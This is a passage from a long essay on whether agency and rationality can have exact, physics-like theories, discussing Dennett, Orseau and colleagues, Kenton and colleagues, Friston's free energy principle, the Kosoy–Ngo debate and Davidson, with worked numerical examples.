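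Several such patterns can exist in the same data. In one of Dennett's examples, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern with many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with few. If Jones is right 75% of the time and Brown 95%, then on even bets of one pound Jones gains an average of 50p per bet and Brown 90p. But if Brown's calculations take twice as long, Jones makes a pound in the time Brown makes 90p. Dennett thinks neither is mistaken, because they have chosen different trade-offs between simplicity and error, and both get rich. He doesn't think every pattern people claim to see is equally good, though, and remarks that astrologers have only ever made money from theirs by selling them.

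His most useful example for the comparison with physics is the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on, and with any other number it will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. Someone could also arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could then predict the grid by updating every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out white's best move. Looking for the best move takes far less computation, but it sometimes gives the wrong answer, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine.

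The same object can therefore have an exact physical description and an approximate description as an agent. Knowing the exact rule for the cells doesn't make the prediction "white will play the best move" any more accurate. Similarly, the friend of the woman on the last train may be able to predict her only approximately, even if her brain follows exact laws.

A stone is a problem for this account, because "it wants to reach the ground" also predicts its motion better than chance. The natural answer is that Newton's laws predict the motion better with little extra effort, so saying the stone wants something adds nothing. Applying this answer to harder cases requires comparing the two kinds of description on a common scale.

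### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. An observer has two libraries of descriptions. A device description states directly what the system does in response to each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action towards it, with some rate of mistakes. The observer works out how probable the observed behaviour is under each library, averaging over the descriptions in it. If M<sub>g</sub> is the probability under the agent library and M<sub>d</sub> the probability under the device library, and the observer starts with even odds, then Bayes' rule gives

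P(agent) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>)

A stone counts as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground does not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near this temperature". Bacteria are probably borderline too. Many swim in straight runs broken by random turns, and turn less often while the sugar is increasing. Describing this behaviour takes about as long as describing the goal of reaching sugar. At the other extreme, Orseau and colleagues discuss a neural network that plays Go. Its description as a device is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short.

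An ant colony shows a difficulty with this method. Each ant follows simple rules, so a device description of the whole colony is short, but using it means simulating thousands of ants. How much this counts against the description depends on the penalty for computing time. With no penalty, the distinction between agents and devices almost disappears. Anyone can turn an agent description into a device description by adding a program that works out the best action for a given goal, so the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising computing time. But the penalty doesn't apply to the agent description's planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting each bit of a goal's description twice. That may be sensible, but the result then depends on how much weight the observer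 gives to computing time and to the length of the goal's description.

They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. After the triangle had moved in circles for 25 steps, the method gave odds of more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the method gave odds of over 900 to one that it was an agent. When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although neither kind of description fitted well.

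In the most revealing run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. If the agent library contains only agents with a fixed goal, the figures Orseau and colleagues report imply odds of about a trillion to one in favour of a device. Once they allowed for agents that change their goals, the odds for the same path became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

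These odds also don't measure how much agency a system has. They usually grow the longer the observer watches, because evidence accumulates, even if the system stays the same. By contrast, the momentum of a cart rolling steadily along a track doesn't depend on how long anyone watches it.

### Changing the effects of an action

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, an observer might wrongly classify it as an agent whose goal is to stop the water. They also point out that when a system has only two possible actions, naming a goal cannot be much shorter than naming the action. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, which excludes the rock because it would not adapt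 if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. It can head left or right, but ice makes it slip in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse's chance of getting it is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right, compared with 0.30 if it heads left. An experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to heading left, its earlier choice depended on where the cheese was.

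The experimenter can also discover what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually went the wrong way, it would learn to head left as well. But it would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected its chance of getting the cheese, so it cares about position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments can correctly identify a system's decisions and goals. The proof assumes, among other things, that every agent responds to every change in the best possible way. Real mice don't, so an experimenter who sees no change in behaviour may be looking at either a device or an agent that learns slowly.

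By this test, a thermostat on its own is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. The same reasoning applies to bacteria. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. A single bacterium may never stop doing this, but natural selection might eliminate the behaviour in its descendants.

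Whether an ant colony counts as an agent depends on which change the experimenter makes. In experiments on Argentine ants in the 1980s, colonies given both a long and a short bridge to food from the start mostly settled on the short one. When researchers added the short bridge later, after the ants had marked the long one with scent, most ants stayed on the long one.

A chess program that plans by looking ahead from a written list of rules will play differently as soon as someone edits the list. But a trained neural network that chooses its moves without looking ahead will keep playing the old game until someone retrains it, so it is not an agent by this test. In the comparison of agents with devices, such a network was one of the clearest agents. The two definitions therefore give opposite answers about the same program. Further experiments on it would not settle which definition is right,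 because supporters of each can agree about everything the program does and would do.

### Frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that disagreements like this are unavoidable. It starts from four common conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust what it does to pursue that goal. The paper claims that checking each condition requires first making a choice, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame.

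- The boundary of an ant colony can include the scent trails or leave them out. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts into a causal model. A model that includes the thermostat's designers may identify an agent that a smaller model leaves out.
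- Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, for much the same reason that any behaviour maximises some utility function.
- A chess program that always makes the same move in the same position adapts to its opponent if different moves in different positions count as adaptation. If only a change in its way of choosing moves counts, it doesn't adapt at all.

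Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they offer neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof. They also call the choices arbitrary, but their examples don't support a claim that strong. Several boundaries can be reasonable without all boundaries being equally good. For example, an observer who ignores the scent trails will predict an ant colony's behaviour badly. They suggest that predictive power might be a principle for choosing between frames.

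Depending on a frame does not make a quantity vague. Momentum depends on one too. The two carts that collided and stuck together had a total momentum of 6 kg m/s relative to the track. Someone who walks beside them at 1 m/s in the same direction will measure only 3. The two observers can reconcile their results with a simple rule,

p′ = p − MV

where p is the momentum relative to the track, M is the total mass of 3 kg, V is the walker's velocity and p′ is the momentum relative to the walker. The rule holds both before and after the collision, so both observers find that momentum is conserved, and both predict the same motion of the joined carts. (At speeds close to that of light the rule needs Einstein's corrections, but it remains exact.)

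Nobody has such a rule for agency. Knowing that a thermostat fails the test in *Discovering Agents* is not enough to calculate whether the thermostat and its designers will pass it together. Finding out requires studying the designers and repeating the test. Someone may still find a general rule, and Abel and colleagues speculate that the building blocks for a formal theory of frames already exist. For now, the lack of a conversion rule distinguishes agency from momentum much more clearly than frame dependence does.

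Davidson was more hopeful about interpretations of people's minds. He compared two rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature and convert exactly. Utilities work like this in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, where observers can differ only in their choice of zero and unit. Dennett thought the comparison was flawed. He imagined that Brown and Jones each have an interpretation of a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well in the long run and dismiss their failures as noise, but their predictions differ on some occasions, including important ones. Choosing Fahrenheit over Celsius never changes a prediction about whether a pond will freeze. Dennett shows how conversion could fail, but he doesn't show that it often does, because he gives no real case in which two such interpretations stayed equally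 good as more evidence came in.

Agency has no definite boundary, which affects the scope of a theory of agency more than its accuracy. An engineer can predict a thermostat's behaviour to within half a degree without deciding whether it is an agent. But a theorist who wants to prove something about all agents has to say which systems count as agents, and researchers who measure how goal-directed a language model is have to choose which goals to test it on.

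### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle, an ambitious attempt to derive agency from physics. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) sets out to describe every "thing" that can be statistically distinguished from its surroundings. Such a thing has a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates its inside from the outside. Anyone who knew the state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the inside does not influence, and active states, which the outside does not influence. In a bacterium, these would be roughly its surface receptors and the filaments it swims with.

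Friston claims that if a thing of this kind persists, settling into a steady pattern of states over the long run, its internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about the world outside. He reserves this interpretation for things whose internal states matter to their behaviour, such as cells and brains, which would leave out a stone. The central quantity is the free energy,

F = −ln p(s, a, λ) + D[q(ψ | λ) ‖ p(ψ | s, a, λ)]

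Here s, a, λ and ψ are the sensory, active, internal and external states, p gives their long-run probabilities, and q is the belief that the internal states encode about the external states. The first term measures surprise, which is large when the thing is in a condition it rarely occupies. D measures how far the belief is from the correct probabilities, and is zero only if they match.

Suppose a bacterium is in a condition it occupies 10% of the time, so its surprise is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The chance that there is sugar ahead is 80%, but its internal state encodes a chance of 50%. D is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22, and F is about 2.53. An equally common internal state that encoded 80% would reduce F to 2.30. If the bacterium also swam into a condition it occupies 40% of the time, F would fall to 0.92. Under the principle, perceiving and acting are two ways of reducing F,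 and theorists do not have to add a goal separately.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examined the mathematics step by step, focusing on an earlier version of the argument. They found that papers define the Markov blanket in different ways. One definition concerns which states directly influence which, another which states are statistically independent, and neither implies the other. They also gave a counterexample to the central lemma, that a suitable belief q always exists. If q may depend on the sensory and active states as well as the internal ones, the lemma holds, but trivially, because a theorist can define q as the correct probabilities. They concluded that interpreting internal states as beliefs was not sufficiently justified.

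Biehl and colleagues also show that, under a set of assumptions in a later version, sensory states cannot directly influence internal states, and active states cannot directly influence the outside. A bacterium's receptors could then affect its interior only through its active states, which makes it odd to call the receptors sensory. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether these problems are fixable, and say that the general idea may still be worth pursuing.

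Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, argued that the principle in its usual form is uninformative about the behaviour of many physical systems. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, replied that their derivations are largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He accepted that the usual form is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectured that a version about paths through time, instead of states, would restore the principle's explanatory power. This conjecture is a fair response, but it leaves the derivation of agency from physics unfinished.

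Some defenders of the free energy principle say that critics are wrong to expect a falsifiable theory of how things behave. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) describes the principle as so simple that it is almost tautological, and no more falsifiable than Hamilton's principle of least action, from which physicists can derive the equations of motion. Least action does not tell anyone how to throw a ball, but it provides what they need to simulate a particular throw. Observations could still show that the free energy principle's assumptions are false of some class of real things.

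The comparison with least action is only partly convincing. A physicist simulating a throw puts in the ball's mass and the strength of gravity, and can reuse both numbers for every other throw. A modeller applying the free energy principle to a bacterium has to put in the long-run probabilities of its states, which already summarise much of its behaviour. She can guess these probabilities and test the guess, but most of the prediction then comes from the guess, just as it comes from the assumed fitness values when a biologist uses the Price equation.

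The objections of Biehl and colleagues do not affect models that assume a bacterium acts to minimise free energy. Such models can make predictions that an experiment could refute. But they treat the bacterium as an agent by assumption, and a modeller could treat a thermostat the same way.

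## Whether a simple theory of agency should be expected

Nobody has yet found a theory that predicts agents exactly without someone first supplying utilities, a programming language or long-run probabilities. The failures so far could mean that no such theory exists or that researchers have not looked for long enough. People in the debate therefore argued from more general considerations, such as which kinds of thing have turned out to have simple theories.

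### Kosoy's argument

In her replies to Ngo's essay, Kosoy gave the most developed argument for expecting a simple theory:

1. Fundamental things have simple theories, while arbitrary instances of things do not.
2. Rationality is fundamental, because it is how people find correct theories, including those of physics.
3. So rationality has a simple theory, even if each particular mind is complicated.

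Her example of an arbitrary instance is the coastline of Africa. Suppose a surveyor follows its roughly 30,000 kilometres and records one of eight compass directions for each kilometre. The list takes 3 bits per kilometre, or 90,000 bits, and no short equation will reproduce it. But Africa is only one of the many continents across all planets. A theory of how planets develop can be much shorter, because it only has to cover which continent shapes are possible and which are likely.

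Kosoy based this contrast on Occam's razor, the rule that simpler theories deserve more confidence than complicated ones that fit the evidence equally well. The rule has served physicists well, but it only ranks the theories that fit and doesn't guarantee that any of them will be simple. If every simple theory of a subject fails, someone who follows the rule will choose the least complicated theory that fits, which may still be very complicated.

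The claim that rationality is fundamental drew more disagreement. Ngo, writing as ricraz, granted to Kosoy that people need intelligence to understand physics, but he didn't think this made intelligence simple. He pointed out that people use mathematics to analyse tic-tac-toe, even though mathematics is much more complex. He added that most human reasoning consists of drawing links between vague concepts, which nobody is close to formalising. Kosoy answered that she did not know what acquiring knowledge would be like in the world he imagined. Another reader proposed that rationality comes before physics in the order of discovery but after it in the order of what things are made of. This didn't satisfy a reader who sided with Ngo, who accepted that rationality is fundamental in some sense but denied that it must therefore have a simple core.

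That denial seems correct. Astronomers needed eyes before they could learn anything about the planets, and an eye is far more complicated than an orbit. But the example also suggests what Kosoy could say in reply. An eye is one arbitrary instrument, whereas the optics that limits all such instruments is simple. The smallest angle that an eye or telescope can resolve is about

θ = 1.22 λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the opening. For green light and a pupil 5 millimetres wide, this is about half an arcminute, and people with good sight manage about one. Kosoy expects a theory of rationality to resemble optics, not the anatomy of the eye. She may be right, but the fact that people need rationality in order to do science doesn't show it, since they need eyes as well.

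Kosoy later rebuilt the argument by comparing the sciences. The cleanest subjects are mathematics and fundamental physics, and theories get messier as scientists move on to molecules, organisms, minds and economies. Her explanation was that nobody should expect a theory to be simpler than the specification of its subject. A general theory of planets should be simpler than a detailed description of the Earth, because the description also has to include whatever distinguishes the Earth from other planets. In terms of length, the idea is roughly

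length of a theory ≈ length of the general laws + length of what singles out the subject

On this account, human psychology is messy because specifying human beings takes a lot of information, including many accidents of primate evolution. The class of systems that do well in a wide range of environments can be specified in one line, so a theory of such systems could be short.

This version explains why biology is messier than physics, which the appeal to fundamental things did not, but it has two weaknesses when applied to agents. Researchers do not agree on what an agent is, so nobody knows how long the specification would be. And even a subject with a short specification may have no short theory that people can use. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the result of perfect play from every position. Programmers have calculated these results for all positions with up to seven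 pieces, and the compressed results take up about 18 terabytes. Nobody knows a short set of principles that could replace that data. The rules are a short theory in principle, but using them takes an enormous amount of computation, and Ngo refused to count AIXI for the same reason.

### Whether better algorithms are simpler

One participant had agreed with Kosoy until reading Ngo's essay. The participant now thought that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better, and gave matrix multiplication as an example. Matrices are rectangular grids of numbers. Suppose the first has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The method taught in schools calculates the top left number of the product as ae + bg, which takes two multiplications. The other three numbers also take two each, for a total of eight.

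In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. It builds the top left number from four of them:

ae + bg = (a + d)(e + h) + d(g − e) − (a + b)h + (b − d)(g + h)

Strassen's method is harder to remember and understand, but its advantage grows with the size of the grid, because a large grid can be treated as a two-by-two grid of smaller ones. For grids with 1,024 rows and columns, the school method takes 8<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, multiplications, and Strassen's takes 7<sup>10</sup>, or about 282 million. For grids with n rows and columns, the work grows roughly as n<sup>3</sup> with the school method and n<sup>2.81</sup> with Strassen's. Mathematicians have since reduced the exponent to about 2.37, but with methods so complicated that they would save time only on grids too large for any computer. If thinking is similar, the best ways to think may be very long and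 hard to understand.

Kosoy replied that a theory can describe what is achievable even if the best algorithm is complicated. Let ω be the lowest exponent that methods for matrix multiplication can approach, which many mathematicians suspect is 2. She thought it likely either that some method gets arbitrarily close to ω and is simple enough for people to find and analyse, or that the methods grow longer without limit as they approach ω and are impractically hard to find. In the second case, she expected there to be a proof of this that people could understand. Either way, people would know how much work matrix multiplication takes and how hard it is to improve on a given method. She expects a theory of intelligence to provide the same kind of knowledge, by defining intelligence and predicting how much of it is possible for an algorithm of a given length and running time.

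The reply rebuts the claim that complicated algorithms rule out a simple theory. It is less convincing as a reason to expect one, because people may never find either the simple method or the proof. More than half a century after Strassen's algorithm, nobody has shown whether ω is 2 or greater than 2. Kosoy called her two cases only likely, and said she did not know much about research on the problem.

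The same reader then pointed to machine learning, which can produce an algorithm that works well but is long and hard to prove anything about. Kosoy blamed this on the youth of the field. People built cannons before Newton's mechanics and engines before thermodynamics, and computational learning theory already gives guarantees about how well a learned rule will do on new cases. A simple guarantee of this kind holds with probability 1 − δ:

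error on new cases ≤ error on the training examples + √[ (B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ]

Here B is the number of bits needed to write the rule in a code chosen beforehand, and m is the number of training examples, which must be drawn independently from the same source as the new cases. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 100-bit rule will do at most 2.7 percentage points worse on new cases than on the examples. For a neural network with a million 32-bit weights, the limit is about 1,490 percentage points, which is useless because no rule can be wrong more than 100% of the time. Such networks still often do well on new cases.

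Shah similarly noted in the debate that theories of this kind gave no tight limits on error for the main successes of deep learning. Researchers have since obtained meaningful limits for some large networks by compressing them first. This fits Kosoy's view that the field is young. However, we still can't tell from a guarantee about average error which cases a network will get wrong.

### Electromagnetism and the planets

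Filan's comparison with electromagnetism, where engineers have to measure the permittivity of each material, allows for some mess. The charge that two parallel metal plates hold for each volt between them, for example, is

C = εA / d

where A is the area of each plate, d is the gap and ε is the permittivity of whatever fills it. Plates 10 centimetres square and a millimetre apart have a capacitance of about 89 picofarads in a vacuum, and about six times that with a typical glass in between. That one measured factor stands in for an enormous number of atoms.

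In a theory of agents, the measured input would be the hardware. Filan hoped theorists would find a more precise way than complexity theory now offers to state how much computation a system has available. He admitted that AIXI's dependence on a programming language troubled him. When Demski pressed him, he was unsure whether a theory of rationality would end up closer to electromagnetism or to population genetics.

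For agency to be modelled as precisely as physical laws, a few measured numbers would have to summarise everything about an agent's machinery that matters to its behaviour. Even in physics, such numbers can vary with conditions. Water's permittivity, which describes its response to an electric field, is about 80 times that of a vacuum when the field changes slowly but only about 1.8 times for visible light. Engineers can manage this because the value varies smoothly and they can tabulate it. A similar table for a human being might need an entry for every kind of situation, which would make it the long description that a theory was supposed to replace.

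Another reader defended the search for simple laws with a parable about early astronomers. One group assumes that the planets follow a simple mathematical rule, guesses that they move in circles and tries to measure them. The other group insists that nature always has exceptions and that nobody will ever find a simple model. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors find the laws because they keep looking, which the second group has no reason to do.

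Ngo replied that planetary motion is relatively easy to formalise, and that astronomers can only observe, not experiment. He thought a fairer comparison was with sociologists who want to know what makes people happy, or investors who want to know which new companies will succeed. In those fields, people who doubt that there are simple laws can make progress through experiment, while believers may spend years on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions. He considered the habit of using examples from physics a good instance of rationality realism.

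Another reader supported him with a case from Jim Manzi's book *Uncontrolled* (2012). In one experiment, 30% of shoppers who stopped at a table with six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a table with 24. This seemed to show a general law that too much choice puts people off, but supermarkets, which run thousands of such tests, find that the effect depends on the product, the shop and the time of year.

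On the other side, someone objected that planetary motion only looks easy to formalise now that people have done it. The history gives some support to each side. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler, who firmly believed that the heavens followed a geometrical plan, had a model of Mars based on a circle. It disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Kepler trusted the observations and gave up the circle, but his belief in simple laws kept him working until he found the ellipse. He was also lucky, because the orbit of Mars is only about 0.4% narrower than it is long, so his wrong guess was already very close. The usual first guess about agents is that they maximise expected utility, and we would need measurements to tell whether it is anything like as close.

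Examples of success are also easy to cherry-pick. In the comments on Altair's essay on agent foundations, a critic complained that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that did not. Another reader answered that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that much scientific progress began with abstract thought, from Galileo's idea of velocity at an instant to Turing's machines. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded only because scientists then tested and corrected them. Nobody in the exchange had counted the failures, so these examples are not a reliable basis for estimating how likely a theory of agents is to succeed.

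### Messy minds

Ngo's main reason for doubt was that the examples of intelligence we have are messy:

1. Brains are messy, and so are people's concepts and inferences and the neural networks that come closest to imitating them.
2. If the known examples of intelligence are messy, intelligence in general probably has no simple theory.

The description of the examples is mostly fair, though a traditional chess program is one exception. It searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by a written rule. Its information about the board and its goal are in separate pieces of code that people can read. But such programs are narrow, and the systems with the widest abilities are the hardest to read. Evolution and the training of neural networks both select for performance, with little pressure towards designs that people can understand, so their products may make intelligence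 look messier than it has to be.

The step from messy examples to a messy theory is weaker. As one participant noted, a full account of how birds work would be incredibly complex, but engineers needed very little of it to build aircraft that are faster and carry more. The lift on a wing is

lift = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wings and C a coefficient that engineers measure or simulate for each shape of wing. With air at 1.2 kg per cubic metre, a speed of 12 m/s, wings of 0.2 square metres and a coefficient of 0.6, the lift is about 10 newtons, enough to hold up a one-kilogram gull. The equation works just as well for an airliner. Feathers, muscles and nerves do not appear in it.

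Kosoy gave Ngo a similar answer. She attributed the mess in brains to the details of biological hardware, the environments in which brains evolved, and accidents. A theory of intelligence would describe the whole space of possible minds, in which brains are only one rather arbitrary point. This is a good answer to the argument from mess, but it also makes her theory less useful for predicting a particular agent, just as the equation for lift can't be used to work out which roof a gull will land on. A short theory of all possible minds would probably leave out most of what distinguishes human beings from other minds, and someone trying to predict what a particular person will do needs that information.

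Ngo also doubted that agents will become less messy as they become more intelligent, since he thought that a much smarter agent might still be an assemblage of parts without clear beliefs. The theorems about what capable agents must know count against a strong version of this doubt, but they don't rule out a weaker version because they leave open how an agent stores and uses its information.

### The limit of perfect rationality

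The distinction that Ngo drew in 2020 between working intelligence and its limit led him to an argument against the methods of agent foundations. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Some concepts that make sense in ordinary cases stop making sense when people push them to an extreme.
2. This happens mainly to concepts that people cannot formalise.
3. Intelligence is probably one of them.
4. Agent foundations mostly studies its extreme, perfect rationality.

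He concluded that this research may mislead, and that studying how intelligence works in actual systems would be a better way to learn what it is. He drew a comparison with electricity, where physicists knew how voltage, current and resistance are related long before they knew that the current in a wire is a flow of electrons.

Ngo's example of perfect fitness shows well how a concept can fail at the extreme. If a bacterium and all its descendants divided every 20 minutes, they would weigh thousands of times as much as the Earth after two days. Fitness is relative to an environment, and these bacteria would have no environment left. Ngo doubted that biologists could have discovered evolution by thinking about organisms that live forever or have unlimited offspring, though he acknowledged that Thomas Malthus did something similar in asking where unchecked population growth would lead.

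But other extremes make perfectly good sense. Ngo himself mentioned Einstein's thought experiments about very high speeds. In 1824 Sadi Carnot considered an ideal heat engine with no waste and found what physicists now write as

maximum efficiency = 1 − T<sub>cold</sub> / T<sub>hot</sub>

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 800 degrees on this scale and gives it off at 300 can turn at most 62.5% of the heat into work. No real engine reaches this figure, but it applies to all of them, including ones that nobody has designed. So the extreme of a concept can be incoherent or extremely useful, and theorists have to check each case.

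AIXI supports Ngo's worry but not his explanation of it. Its formula is exact but depends on the choice of programming language, so defining a concept exactly doesn't ensure that its extreme is unique. The failure was still informative, because it showed theorists that they would have to justify their choice of language.

Demski denied that agent foundations is mainly about the extreme. He said that the field had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory, in which agents update probabilities and maximise expected utility, and was trying to break it down and fit it into the physical world. He gave logical induction as one example. He accepted that much of the work still assumes infinite or enormous computing power, because researchers begin with the ideal and bring it "down to Earth". Ngo responded that this will not achieve much if the ideal is incoherent.

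Demski thought the starting point had already proved useful. Probability theory grew out of the analysis of gambling games, and people who multiply amounts of money by their probabilities often make good decisions. He also mentioned a case in which this works badly. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Betting everything on heads multiplies her expected wealth by 1.2 each round, so someone who maximises expected money will do it every time. The probability that she will have lost everything after ten rounds is 1 − 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or 99.4%. Under a rule that John Kelly published in 1956, she stakes 20% of her money each round, and her wealth typically grows by about 2% per round. Kelly kept the probabilities and changed what the gambler maximises. Demski hopes to revise the ideal of rationality in the same way. The revision worked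 here because the ideal was good enough to repair, and the case for agent foundations depends on whether it can also be repaired for agents who have to think with limited time and memory.

### Davidson's argument against strict laws

Long before this debate, Davidson argued in *Mental Events* (1970) that no strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions. By a strict law he meant one without exceptions or clauses such as "other things being equal". He still thought that every mental event is also a physical event, and that physical events obey strict laws. But whether a law applies to an event depends on how the event is described. When the woman decides to run for her train, someone could describe the same event as a change in her brain, and only that physical description would fit into a strict law.

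His argument can be set out like this:

1. An observer can attribute a belief to someone only if it fits her other beliefs, her desires and her actions well enough to make her reasonably rational as a whole.
2. Physical descriptions do not have to meet this condition.
3. A strict law linking the two would let physical evidence settle what she believes, whether or not the belief fits the rest of her mind.
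4. So there are no such laws.

Suppose researchers have found a pattern of brain activity that has always accompanied the belief that a train leaves at 11:40. They detect it in the woman at 11:35, but she is strolling to the station, tells her friend that she has twenty minutes, and is annoyed when the train leaves without her. Most people would conclude that she believed something else and that the researchers' rule has an exception. Davidson thinks such exceptions are always possible, because evidence from the rest of her life always counts in deciding what she believes.

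The claim about attributing beliefs is plausible, and Tiefensee relies on it when she argues that rationality is a standard. The claim that a strict law would override this standard is more doubtful. Physical concepts have conditions of their own. In Davidson's example, if one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first has to be longer than the third, or we aren't measuring length. Temperature has a similar condition, yet physicists have connected it with the motion of molecules. A defender of Davidson can say that rationality is a different kind of condition, with no counterpart in physics, but that alone doesn't prove that brain states and beliefs never match perfectly. If the researchers' pattern were complicated enough to include everything relevant to how a person walks, speaks and reacts, it might never conflict with the other evidence.

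Critics such as Fodor accept that psychology has no strict laws but deny that this matters much. It isn't a strict law that a winding river wears away its outer bank either, because the river may freeze or someone may line the bank with concrete, yet there is still a science of rivers. Davidson himself allowed that there are useful rough generalisations about the mind. He thought we could make them precise only by switching to the vocabulary of physics, since things outside psychology, such as a blow to the head, constantly interfere with what people think and do.

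If Davidson is right, predictions of what people will do, based on their beliefs and desires, will never be as exact as predictions of momentum. They could still be as good as those of geology or population genetics. Davidson's argument, like Rosenberg's about fitness, would exclude one kind of law and leave many others. It also doesn't count against Kosoy's theory, which would relate information, goals and computing power to one another without mentioning neurons.

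### Ngo's change of mind

In August 2025, Ngo commented under Altair's essay that his position had changed dramatically over the last few years. He now endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, though he would have to reread his own essay to say exactly how close. He also thought that people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics.

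In the same comment, Ngo endorsed another reader's description of a rich existing field that includes Turing on computation, Gödel on logic, Pascal on probability and Darwin on evolution. He called this field the study of intelligent agency and added game theory as a central example. His reversal is less simple than it sounds, because the list includes the theory of evolution, which uses the concept of fitness that he had once contrasted with momentum. The reader who wrote the list was also arguing that people should not expect a single final theory of agents.

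When asked for his reasons, Ngo linked to the closest thing he had to an explanation, but his research since leaving OpenAI gives a fuller idea of them. He sees many similarities between the parts of a mind, whole people, companies, countries and civilisations, so he expects the eventual theory of agency to be "scale-free", meaning that it holds at all these scales. In *Richard Ngo*, his profile for the research programme MATS, he complains that existing frameworks are poor at describing agents that model, threaten or merge with one another. *Hierarchical Agency* separately argues that no good mathematics of this kind exists yet, and calls for a formalism that describes a group of agents as itself an agent, rather than just as a contract that its members voted for.

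Ngo's criticism of expected utility theory begins with a cake. Alice and Bob each want as much of it as possible, and each extra slice matters as much as the last. If they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, and Alice receives a share a, the sum is

wa + (1 − w)(1 − a)

If Alice's weight w is 0.6, the weighted sum equals 0.4 + 0.2a, so the merged agent gives her the whole cake. If w is below one half, Bob gets everything, and if it is exactly one half, the agent doesn't care how the cake is divided. It never prefers an equal split. One commenter objected that people who valued cake in this way would be content with a gamble, and that if each extra slice mattered less than the last, the sum would favour sharing. Ngo agreed but replied that in less ideal bargaining, each side has a reason to lie about its wishes and to break the deal once it starts to lose.

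Ngo prefers to think of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents with rules that reward honesty. These smaller agents might make predictions through a market, choose actions by auction and decide on values by voting. A critic answered that a simple chess program needs no such parts, and also mentioned the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that sails and hunts so much like a single animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. Ngo replied that coalitions and ideal maximisers become alike at the limit, but that coalitions describe agents better until those agents can plan in the real world as precisely as the best programs plan in chess. He therefore no longer doubts that a deep theory exists, but still thinks that theorists should not start from the ideal maximiser.

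He calls the work vague and tentative, and says it needs much more mathematics before it can count as a theory. His change of mind therefore shows what a well-informed critic came to find promising, but it is not yet evidence of an exact theory. If the work succeeded with AI systems, he suggests, someone who knew which of a system's largest parts were active might predict 80% of the variation in its choices. Someone who also knew the next level down might predict 80% of the rest, bringing the total to 96%, and a third level would bring it to 99.2%. These numbers illustrate what he hopes for, and nobody has measured them. Such a theory would become exact only gradually, as people added more detail about the particular agent.

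## How accurately human choices are predicted

Nobody has measured the percentages that Ngo hopes for, but economists and psychologists have measured how well existing theories predict what people do. Some theories capture nearly all the predictable variation in an experiment, while the best predictions of how a child's life will go are little better than a guess. To compare these results, we need a measure that accounts for how predictable the behaviour is.

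### Completeness

An error rate means little by itself. Someone who correctly predicted whether a share would rise or fall 55% of the time could get rich, but an astronomer who did no better with the Earth's movements would be a failure. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore proposed a measure that they call completeness:
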